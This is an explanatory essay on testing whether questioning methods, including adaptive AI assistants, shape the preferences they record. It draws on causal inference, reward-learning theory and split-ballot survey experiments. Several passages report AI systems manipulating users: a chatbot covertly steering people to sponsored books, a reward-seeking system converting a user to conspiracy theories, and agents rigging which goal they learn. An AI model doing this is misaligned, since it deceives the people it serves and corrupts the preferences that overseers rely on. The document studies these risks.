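# Testing whether a method of asking people their preferences shapes the answers it records

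## How a questioner can shape the preferences it records

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Pollsters do it before elections, market researchers before product launches, and economists when they need to value something nobody sells, such as a clean river. AI systems now do it during conversations to decide what to recommend or how to behave. The questioner chooses what to ask, how to word it and in what order, and these choices can change the preferences recorded. There are experimental and statistical methods for testing whether a particular questioner's choices had this effect.

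An *elicitation policy* is the rule that decides which question a person gets next and how to word it. The term comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), where it means any procedure that interacts with a person and produces a description of what they want. A *recorded preference* is whatever the system writes down or infers about the person from their answers.

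A printed questionnaire is the simplest kind of elicitation policy, since everyone gets the same questions in the same order. An adaptive policy chooses each question based on earlier answers. Li and colleagues built one with GPT-4. At each turn, they gave the model a description of the topic and the conversation so far, and prompted it for a question that would be informative and easy to answer. A participant who mentioned Reddit soon got questions about favourite subreddits, which another participant would never see. *VISTA* (2026), a system that infers people's values from a few survey answers, updates a probability distribution over the person's values after every reply. It then scores each unasked question by how much it would help predict the answers the system is meant to predict, and asks the one with the highest score. It stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction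 of that person's starting score. Two people can therefore get different questions, and a different number of them, which saves respondents time but makes their records harder to compare.

### Three ways a record can depend on the policy

A hypothetical travel assistant helps people such as Ana choose between an overnight coach at £40 and a sleeper train at £110. Before it records a traveller's preference, it can ask about price or about comfort.

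Suppose the assistant always finishes by asking Ana whether she wants the coach or the sleeper. She picks the sleeper after four questions about legroom, noise and sleep, but she would have picked the coach after four questions about her budget. This difference in her reply to the same question is called *answer change*.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people on six everyday decisions, in which an assistant either did or did not ask clarifying questions first. People who got the questions felt better understood, spent less time checking the assistant's response, and accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones. A system that treats each acceptance as a sign of what the user wants would therefore record more satisfaction merely because it had asked questions. But the experiment only compared asking with not asking, so a developer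 could not use it to tell which of two sets of questions has the larger effect.

Now suppose Ana would give the same answer to any question about sleep or money, whenever it was asked. She likes a good night's sleep, but she likes saving money rather more. One version of the assistant asks only whether she would like to lie flat, and another asks only whether she would like to save £70. She truthfully says yes to each, so the first version records that she prefers the sleeper and the second that she prefers the coach. One of these records is wrong, even though her answers were true and the questioning didn't change them. This is *selective coverage*, in which the questions cover some of her considerations and miss others.

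*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives a numerical example with simulated shoppers whose preferences are fixed. Two pairs of headphones are scored out of ten on three attributes, of which the second is comfort and the third is battery life. Pair A scores 9, 4 and 6 and costs 103; pair B scores 4, 10 and 6 and costs 114. The assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life. One shopper puts 68% of the weight on the first attribute, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. Another puts 22% on the first attribute, 68% on comfort and 10% on battery life. Both honestly answer "comfort", so the recommender picks B for both. On the study's utility scale, B is better than A for the second shopper (0.801 against 0.530) but clearly worse for the first (0.525 against 0.760). Because the two transcripts are identical, a reader could not tell from them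 which recommendation was bad.

A *selection artefact* also makes two policies look different, but it changes nobody's answer or record. Suppose 50 out of 100 travellers tell the assistant that comfort matters to them, and 30 of those 50 would pay the extra £70 for the sleeper. None of the other 50 would. A fixed questionnaire puts the £70 question to all 100, and 30% say yes. An adaptive assistant puts it only to the 50 who said comfort matters, and 60% say yes. The percentages differ only because the two policies put the question to different groups. Both policies record the sleeper for the same 30 travellers and the coach for the same 70, but an analyst who compared only the percentages might conclude that adaptive questioning had doubled people's willingness to pay.

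*Influence* means that a different questioning policy would have changed a person's answer to the same later question, or the preference recorded for them. Answer change and selective coverage both count as influence. A selection artefact does not, because it disappears once the analyst compares like with like. In practice, selective coverage and a selection artefact can be hard to distinguish. If five of the skipped travellers would have paid the £70, the adaptive assistant would record them under "coach" but the fixed questionnaire would not, so skipping the question is selective coverage for those five.

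### The answer nobody sees

All of this turns on what Ana *would have* said. If the comfort questions came first, her reply after the price questions is a *counterfactual answer*, the one she would have given under the policy that did not question her. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the difficulty in general form. Write Y(comfort) for Ana's final choice after the comfort questions and Y(price) for her choice after the price questions, with 1 for the sleeper and 0 for the coach. The effect on Ana of asking about comfort instead of price is

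Y(comfort) − Y(price),

and nobody can compute it, because only one of the two terms ever happens. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Questioning Ana twice, once each way, would show whether the method changes her answers only under two assumptions, which Holland named temporal stability (her response does not depend on when the test takes place) and causal transience (the first round does not affect the second). Both are reasonable for a light switch, but assuming causal transience for a person comes close to assuming that earlier questions don't affect later replies, which is what the test is meant to find out. If four questions about legroom can alter Ana's next reply, they may also alter the one after it. Even if they don't, she will remember what she said the first time.

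Asking Ana whether the questions swayed her isn't enough either, because she may not have noticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles high, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people in that condition reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its purpose, 40.7% chose a sponsored title and 14.6% reported noticing bias. The chatbot was openly recommending books, which gave it more room to push than a list of questions would. If so few people notice bias in that setting, their own reports are a poor way to detect milder influence.

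What does work is to give up on Ana and study many travellers. Imagine 1,000 of them. Whatever the assistant asks, 300 will choose the sleeper and 500 will choose the coach; the other 200 go along with the questions, and pick the sleeper after comfort and the coach after price. If all 1,000 got the comfort questions, 50% would choose the sleeper. If all got the price questions, 30% would. The average effect is 20 percentage points:

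E[Y(comfort)] − E[Y(price)] = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20,

where E stands for the average over all the travellers.

We can't observe all the travellers under both policies, but we can estimate the difference by tossing a coin to decide whether each traveller gets the comfort questions or the price questions. Because the toss doesn't depend on who likes trains, each group, or *arm*, of 500 people will contain roughly 150 sleeper loyalists, 250 coach loyalists and 100 people who follow the questions. About 50% of the comfort arm and 30% of the price arm will choose the sleeper. Each arm shows roughly what the whole population would have chosen under its policy, so the difference between them estimates the 20-point effect without anyone seeing any counterfactual answers. With arms of this size, chance will seldom put the estimate off by more than about six points.

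If a coin flip doesn't decide who gets which questions, the comparison can give a badly wrong estimate of their effect. Suppose the assistant looks at past bookings and sends the comfort questions to the 300 sleeper loyalists and the price questions to everyone else. Then 100% of the first group choose the sleeper and 0% of the second do. The gap is 100 percentage points, although the true average effect is still 20.

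Group size also affects whether a study can detect influence. Li and colleagues looked for it in their GPT-4 study. Participants spent up to five minutes either answering the model's questions or writing down their preferences unaided, then judged a set of test cases. The share of "yes" judgements was about the same whether or not people had talked to the model, and the researchers reported no effect. But they had only 20 to 30 people for each method in each subject area. With groups that small, a shift of 20 points on a single test case could go undetected. A push in the same direction across all the test cases would have been easier to see, so the finding is evidence against a large general effect, but smaller or more specific effects could easily have been missed.

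### Incentive, influence and intent

A printed form can influence people by accident, but an adaptive learner deserves a closer look for two reasons. The first is that it must predict replies to do its job. *VISTA* fits a statistical model of how people answer each question, which it needs to rank the questions. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used language models to forecast people's choices in chatbot conversations, including choices where the chatbot described the same options to some people as lives saved and to others as lives lost. A system that can forecast how wording affects people's answers could use those forecasts to choose wording that steers them.

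The second reason is that the questioner may earn more from some answers than from others. The travel assistant might earn a commission on sleeper tickets. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) develops ways to auction the follow-up prompts and questions that an AI assistant shows, so a shoe company could pay for the assistant to bring up trail running.

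A system can have an incentive to change a user's preferences even when no money is involved. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system whose only reward is the user's approval at each moment. In one example, the system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it converts him, and every later exposure scores +100. Over any run of more than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to convert Bob and keep exposing him. A travel assistant whose makers reward it whenever travellers accept its bookings would have the same incentive if a few early questions could make travellers easier to please. Theorists call a learning process *riggable* when its expected conclusion depends on the learner's own policy, and *uninfluenceable*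 when the conclusion depends only on facts outside the learner's control.

A questioner's incentive to favor one answer is a reason to test for influence, but it doesn't show how much influence the questions have. In the headphone study, Jiapeng Li told a language model in one condition that the platform would benefit from the sale of a particular product, but that it should remain helpful. The model's questions changed none of the 40 recommendations, and the sponsored product won 40% of the time, the same as with neutral questions. The figure rose to 70% only when the instructions told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's. These are small synthetic cases built on one template, so they provide little evidence of how commercial assistants behave.

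In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective. They note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training. A randomized experiment on travellers can show that the assistant influenced them, but not whether it intended to. The 20-point gap would look the same if the assistant had planned it for the commission, if it had picked up the habit by chance in training, or if a designer had happened to put the comfort questions first. The distinction may not matter much to Ana, who has a £110 ticket either way, but an investigator who wants to tell these cases apart has to examine what the assistant's training rewarded, what it represents internally, and whether its questions change when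 the commission moves from the train to the coach.

### When the question makes the preference

Ana may not have a preference until someone asks, although the example so far has assumed that she does. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often form their preferences while being asked. In one experiment, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered two bets, one with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Counting the possible losses, both were worth nine chips on average. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists who tried to discredit the result mostly reproduced it,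 although a few later market experiments eliminated it with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Neither the choices those gamblers made nor the prices they set obviously show which bet they really preferred. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude more generally that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to the human judgements that developers use to train language models. It argues that what comes to mind when people are asked determines their reply, so they may reply differently at another time.

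If Ana is like the gamblers, she may have no answer that is free of influence, and it makes no sense to look for a policy that leaves her answer untouched. The coin toss still works, because it only compares one policy with another. It can show that the share of travellers put on the sleeper is 20 percentage points higher with the comfort questions than with the price questions. But random assignment can't settle which of the two records to act on if the questions formed the preference in both.

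## What independence from the questioner requires, and what averages can show

If the comfort questions and the price questions each put half the travellers on the sleeper, the choice of questions could still have decided every single record. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains why, through a theoretical analysis of artificial agents that learn what their goal is while already pursuing it. Some goals are easier to achieve than others, so such an agent can score higher by "learning" an easy one.

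### Two kinds of independence

The agent takes actions and receives observations, and the complete sequence of both is its history, h. In an interview the actions are questions and the observations are replies, so a history is a transcript. A reward function, R, gives every possible history a score, and so represents a goal. A *reward-function learning process* is a rule that turns a finished history into probabilities over reward functions:

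P(R | h).

The travel assistant has a rule like this. It takes a transcript and records, with more or less confidence, whether Ana wants the sleeper or the coach. The definition is broad enough to cover even an agent that writes down whichever goal would be easiest and then reads its own note, so Armstrong and colleagues added two conditions that a good process should meet.

The weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after history h, weighted by their probabilities. If a transcript leaves the assistant 70% sure of the sleeper, e(h) is 70% of the sleeper's reward function plus 30% of the coach's. The process is unriggable if

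Σ P(h | π) · e(h), summed over all complete histories h,

is the same for every policy π. Here P(h | π) is the probability, given the learner's beliefs about the world, that policy π will produce history h. The same must hold from any point partway through the conversation. A learner with an unriggable process can't expect to move its conclusion in a chosen direction by choosing its questions.

The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, brings in the environment, μ, which is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the learner might do. For Ana, μ includes what she would say to each question in each possible order. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) picks out the right reward function from the environment alone, and if for every history

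P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The last term is what the learner believes about the world after seeing the history. Learning about goals is then just learning facts.

An uninfluenceable learner still controls how much it finds out. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of a coin that has landed unseen, where heads means one goal and tails means another. An agent has an even chance of becoming certain of either goal if it looks, and stays at 50–50 if it doesn't. Looking changes the spread of the possible conclusions but not their average. Turning the coin to heads is rigging because it changes the average.

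The distinction also explains what goes wrong in selective coverage. The assistant asked Ana only whether she would like to lie flat, then recorded a firm preference for the sleeper. If it had instead recorded that it didn't yet know how she weighs sleep against £70, the record would have been incomplete but not biased towards the sleeper.

### A child asks about a career

The paper's main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, and the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers the parents would give. The properties of the learning process depend on how likely the child thinks each environment is.

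| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on which career | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them. But if the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", there is nothing to discover, and the child decides the career by deciding which parent to ask.

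When the four combinations of parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but that choice still determines the career whenever the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues prove that no rule based on the environment alone could produce the child's conclusions. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career. Her answer is consistent with this world, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, medicine must be the right career in the same world, which contradicts the first conclusion.

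The researchers then trained simulated agents on a small grid, where each step subtracted 0.1 points and the father stood nearer than the mother. When the four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the agent learned to ask the father because the walk was shorter, and it expected to score 5.2 on average. If the mother's answer counts as the correct one, the agent averaged 2.45, because it pursued the wrong goal whenever the parents disagreed. The two careers were equally likely, so an analyst who looked only at how often the agent ended up with each goal would not have noticed the problem.

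Riggable processes produced odder behaviour. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither stayed evenly split between the two goals. The agent learned to skip the question and go straight to the banker's money, which gave it a nominal score of 4.9 but a true score of −0.1.

A riggable learner may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother carries an extra one-point penalty under both reward functions, so that asking the father is better whichever career is right. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will still ask the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can lead to such a loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled, and that an unriggable process never does.

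### Unriggable, but reversed every time

Unriggability alone is weak protection, as the paper shows with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The swap reverses its goal in every game, but the chance that it is rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. An agent that maximises reward will still make the swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

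Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected conclusion after every history, in a world that responds to the learner's actions with the same probabilities. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

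The equivalent process may be a strange one, though. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the paper's construction gives the world where both parents say "banker" a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. It is hard to imagine a parent meaning that. The two worlds where the parents disagree get an even mix of the banker's and doctor's reward functions. If the mother says "banker", the child averages over the two worlds that remain possible and gets exactly the banker's reward function, as before.

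A later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, has a more intuitive equivalent, in which a ghost with a fixed opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. The process is now uninfluenceable because the child is learning a single fact, the ghost's opinion. Each parent still gives each answer exactly as often as before, so a child who can ask only once cannot tell the ghost from two parents with independent opinions.

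### What a comparison of averages tests

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about artificial learners, not experiments on respondents, so applying their definitions to a randomized comparison is an inference beyond their paper. The only change needed is to replace the single child, who is unsure about one pair of parents, with 1,000 children whose parents have definite opinions, so that the share of families of each type stands in for the child's probabilities. A coin toss then sends each child to the mother or the father.

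The difference between the two arms estimates how much the average record depends on the policy. If the gap is real, a learner able to choose between the two policies could rig the result. A real gap also shows that the process is influenceable, since an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. If there is no gap, choosing between these two policies can't shift the average, although a third policy might. The absence of a gap also doesn't show that the process is uninfluenceable.

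Suppose there are 250 families of each type. Apart from chance variation, 50% of the children in each arm will hear "banker", so the estimated effect will be zero. But 250 children would become bankers if they asked the mother and doctors if they asked the father, and another 250 would do the reverse. The choice of parent therefore decides half of all the records, even though its effects on these two groups cancel out in the average.

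Statisticians have long distinguished Neyman's null hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, from Fisher's, that the effect on every individual is zero (Ding, 2014, *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*). The 1,000 children satisfy Neyman's hypothesis but badly violate Fisher's. A formal test of Fisher's hypothesis can't detect this, because the shares in both arms are equal, as they would be if nobody had been affected. Even when the shares differ, the test can be less sensitive than its strict hypothesis suggests. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, so evidence against Neyman's should also count against Fisher's, but Ding found that in many realistic experiments the analyst would reject Neyman's and fail to reject Fisher's.

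### How many records could depend on the policy

An experiment does put limits on the share of people affected. Let p1 be the share of travellers who choose the sleeper after the comfort questions and p0 the share who choose it after the price questions. Let t be the share who would choose it either way, which nobody can observe. The whole population then divides into four types:

| Type of traveller | Share |
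|---|---|
| Sleeper after either set of questions | t |
| Sleeper only after the comfort questions | p1 − t |
| Sleeper only after the price questions | p0 − t |
| Coach after either set of questions | 1 − p0 − p1 + t |

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, set out the same four types for patients who recover or don't under two treatments. The travellers whose answer depends on the policy are the two middle types, which add up to p0 + p1 − 2t. No share can be negative, so t can't exceed the smaller of p0 and p1, and can't fall below either zero or p0 + p1 − 1. Putting in the extreme values of t gives

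|p1 − p0| ≤ share affected ≤ the smaller of p0 + p1 and 2 − p0 − p1.

In the original travel example, 50% chose the sleeper after the comfort questions and 30% after the price questions, so the share of travellers affected by the questions lies between 20% and 80%. The true figure was 20%, because all 200 travellers whose choice depended on the questions moved the same way. But both arms would give the same percentages if 500 travellers wanted the sleeper only after the comfort questions, 300 wanted it only after the price questions, and the other 200 always took the coach.

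When both arms show 50%, the limits are 0% and 100%, which exclude nothing. Three very different populations of children would all give that result:

| "Banker" from both parents | Only from the mother | Only from the father | From neither | Records that depend on the choice of parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

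Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes the same problem in website testing. If the click rate is 50% on both the old page and the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led every user who clicked before to stop and everyone else to start.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove these limits, because they apply even when the researcher knows p0 and p1 exactly. Gadbury et al. (2004), in *Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, had already shown for clinical trials that an ordinary two-arm design can bound the shares affected but can't determine them exactly. The limits on the share affected are wide unless at least one arm's figure is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if 2% choose the sleeper in one arm and 3% in the other, the policy affects between 1% and 5% of travellers. Zhang and Richardson show that if p0 and p1 both lie between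 5% and 95%, a 95% prediction interval for one person's effect has to include every possible result, namely a change in either direction and no change.

A researcher who assumes that nobody moves against the general trend can treat the gap between the two averages as the share of people affected, but can't confirm that assumption from the averages.

### Splitting the sample

A tester can exploit how easily the cancellation fails. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the child's process stays unriggable only while the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. Suppose the child reads in the mother's diary that she would say "banker". She is now certain to give that answer, while the father still has a 50% chance of giving it, so the child can rig the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

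A researcher can do the same with anything known about respondents before the questioning starts. Suppose that, among the 1,000 children, every mother recommends her own profession. Of the 500 children whose mothers are bankers, 100% hear "banker" if they ask the mother and 50% if they ask the father. For the 500 whose mothers are doctors, the figures are 0% and 50%. The overall averages are still equal, but each group has a gap of 50 points. Within each group, the lower and upper limits on the share of records that depend on the choice of parent are both 50%, so exactly half of the records depend on it. If mothers recommended their own profession only 80% of the time, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

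Kallus derived the best possible limits of this kind for the share of people a change harms. The limits narrow as the researcher learns more about people, but they meet at a single number only in special cases, such as the perfectly predictable mothers. Splitting the sample into subgroups can't reveal a cancellation that depends on something nobody measured, and searching through dozens of subgroups will turn up some gaps by chance.

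Gadbury et al. recommend matching, in which the researcher pairs similar people and gives each member of a pair a different treatment. How much this narrows the limits depends on how good the matches are. Zhang and Richardson mention that giving each person both treatments could add information. In an interview, though, that brings back the problem of the first round of questions affecting the second.

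### Building a record the questioner can't influence

Someone designing a system can try to make it uninfluenceable from the start. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process by choosing a default policy, π₀, and defining the right reward function as the one the original process would have learned under that default:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h), summed over all complete histories h.

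They explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. If it refers to what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the goal is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put a note inside, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

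In the grid experiments, the default was to ask the mother. When the four combinations were equally likely, the converted agent made the longer walk to her and averaged 5.0, while the ordinary agent's true average was 2.45. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the converted agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent scored 9.5 because it first had to walk over and hear an answer it could already predict.

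For the travel assistant, the default could be a fixed questionnaire. The assistant could ask Ana anything it liked, but would use her replies only to predict how she would have answered the questionnaire. This stops the assistant's choice of questions from skewing the record, but the designer's choice still can. If most of the questionnaire is about comfort, the record will favour the sleeper, just as making the mother the default settled the career of every child whose parents disagreed. The record would also leave out anything Ana worked out for herself during the conversation that the questionnaire wouldn't have prompted.

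Carroll and colleagues describe a similar drawback in systems that learn a person's preferences only at the start and then optimise for them. A therapy chatbot trained on what its user initially endorsed could keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that he would otherwise have come to question.

An uninfluenceable goal doesn't guarantee good treatment either. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose goal is to maximise how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Likewise, an assistant that recorded Ana's preference faithfully could still pressure her when she came to pay.

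Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The assistant also needs a reliable way to predict how Ana would have answered a questionnaire she never saw. Its designer could give the questionnaire to a random sample of other travellers and use their answers to check whether the predictions are right on average. However, errors in opposite directions could cancel, and nobody could check the prediction for Ana herself.

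## Split-ballot experiments on wording and order

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment on two questions that look like opposites. Interviewers asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the "allow" group 75% said no, while only 54% of the "forbid" group said yes. Changing the verb therefore changed the recorded opposition to such speeches by 21 percentage points.

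Pollsters of the time called a questionnaire a ballot, and the method became known as the *split-ballot experiment*. A researcher writes two versions of a question, or puts the same questions in two different orders, then gives each respondent one version at random and compares the answers. Everything else stays the same, including the interviewers, the dates and the other questions. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* lists several ways to assign the versions. Interviewers can flip a coin or alternate between respondents, a polling firm can use odd and even last digits of phone numbers, and now a computer can choose. Alternation is the weakest method, because an interviewer who knows which version comes next can let that affect whom to approach.

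The arms of a split-ballot experiment differ in only one respect, so a gap between their answers must come from that difference or from chance. Randomly assigning whole interviews tests the combined effect of everything a questioner does, but it can't isolate which part caused a gap.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook page about the study. Frankovic, who was director of surveys at CBS News, offers two other explanations. "Allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, so some people who would tolerate a speech still say no to allowing it. Alternatively, people without strong opinions may say no to whichever question they are asked. If this second explanation accounted for the whole difference, 54% of Rugg's respondents wanted a ban, 25% wanted to permit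 the speeches, and 21% would have said no to both questions. His data can't confirm this, because nobody answered both. Given only the two groups' results, the choice of verb could have changed the recorded position of anywhere from 21% to 71% of respondents.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the analyst counts people with no opinion. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, a gap of 16 points. Both pairs of figures fit the same answers if about 17% of the "allow" arm and 15% of the "forbid" arm had no opinion and the higher pair excludes them.

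Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and reported the results in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, which became the standard work on the method. Other researchers compared "forbid" and "allow" in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In the US General Social Survey of the same year, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, but 32% said it should not allow them.

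The largest repetition of Rugg's experiment was part of Many Labs, in which Klein and colleagues tested thirteen well-known psychological effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. The forbid/allow difference reappeared and was larger than in Rugg's original. Its size varied between samples, and most of the samples were students or volunteers, so the results don't show how large it would be in any country's general population.

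Even so, a researcher can't assume that the effect will appear on a new topic. When the 1989 General Social Survey also asked about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Effects can also fade with time. Frankovic reports that early in the Iraq war, more Americans said the war was worth its costs when CBS News and *The New York Times* described the outcome as "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when they called it "the result of the war". In later polls the two wordings gave much the same answers.

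Wording effects found in one country do not always appear in others. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in public against them, and 65.8% said yes. When the question asked about allowing "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised approval by 2.8 points in the United States and by 3.5 to 8.0 points in samples from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They had no statistically significant effect in Denmark, France, Iceland, Norway, Sweden or the United Kingdom.

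Silber and colleagues argue that adding the word "freedom" raises approval where people value freedom, and they found larger effects in countries whose residents rated it as more important. But at least 79% of people in every country approved of the speech without the extra words, which left little room for an increase. The main analysis fitted three explanatory variables to only eight countries, so it can't separate the effect of this limit from that of national values with much confidence.

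### From two points to forty

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews several decades of split-ballot experiments on wording and order. The reported effects range from barely measurable to very large.

| Difference between the versions | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the interviewer reads out the answers | Share choosing the first answer | About 2 points higher than when it came later |
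| A general question before or after a specific one | Share saying driving standards have fallen | 34% before, 27% after |
| A statement or its exact opposite, to agree or disagree with | Share blaming individuals more than social conditions for crime | 59.6% by agreeing, 43.2% by disagreeing |
| A preliminary question asking whether the person has an opinion | Share with no opinion | Typically 20 to 25 points higher |
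| An explicit middle answer | Share taking a neutral position | 10 to 49 points higher |
| A list of five answers or a free reply | Share most wanting a sense of accomplishment from a job | 59.1% with the list, 21.3% without |

Schuman and Presser's experiment on jobs comes close to being an example of selective coverage. They gave some people a card listing high income, job security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60% of the people who answered in their own words named something that wasn't on the card, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Someone who wanted pleasant work could honestly pick the closest option on the card, but their answer would not show what they wanted. Schuman and Presser rewrote the list using the open-ended answers, but the new list still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted.

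Asking people first whether they had an opinion removed many of them from the count, but in most cases the remaining answers divided in about the same proportions as they did without that question. When no such question was asked, 30% of respondents gave opinions on proposed laws that few if any of them could have heard of. An explicit "no opinion" option cut that to 10% or less.

A change to one question can also affect the answers to others. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters. Among people who had first been asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. Apparently, people who had asked for fair treatment for their own side felt obliged to offer it to the other. Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment too, using North Korea or another suitable country. Silber and colleagues note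 that the effect reached statistical significance in only 36% of the samples, although it was unmistakable when all the samples were combined. Half of the samples had 103 people or fewer, and an experiment with about 50 people in each group will often miss a moderate effect.

*Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) reports tests of this order effect, and of another between two questions about abortion, on 25,640 people in 12 countries. The researchers predicted in advance what conditions each effect needed. Both effects appeared where their conditions were met, but the abortion effect also appeared in some countries where its conditions were not met, so the usual explanation of it is probably incomplete.

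Even answers to factual questions can depend on what was asked before. In the US National Crime Survey, a random half of adults in the city sample answered many questions about neighbourhood safety and the police before saying whether they had been victims of crime. They reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The earlier questions may have helped them remember crimes, or may have made them more eager to report incidents that the interviewer seemed to want.

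That ambiguity is a general weakness of the design. Kalton and Schuman point out that split-ballot experiments test whether two versions of a question get the same answers, so they usually can't identify the better version. Researchers can sometimes check answers to factual questions against police or medical records, but no such record exists for an opinion.

Two wordings can produce different results without swaying anyone. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes a January 2019 experiment in which 60% of Americans said that plenty of jobs were available in their community, while 48% said that plenty of "good jobs" were. Someone can truthfully say yes to the first and no to the second, because the questions are different. The wording influences the result only if the pollster records both answers as the same opinion about the local economy. This explanation fits "forbid"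 and "not allow" less well, since both would have the same effect on a speaker.

Some researchers accept wording effects and rely on comparisons between groups. A wording that raises every group's approval by the same amount leaves the difference between men and women, or between two countries, unchanged. This held fairly well in the "freedom" experiment, where the countries' percentages under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.90. But Kalton and Schuman give examples where group comparisons do change with the wording. With the printed list of job characteristics, less educated people were more likely to choose security, but in the free replies, mentions of security showed no clear relationship with education.

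Order effects have a more direct remedy. When Pew Research Center finds that the order of two questions matters, it typically reports each question's answers only from people who were asked it first. This removes the influence of the other question in the pair, but it uses only half the sample and doesn't remove the influence of the rest of the questionnaire.

### How many people a test needs

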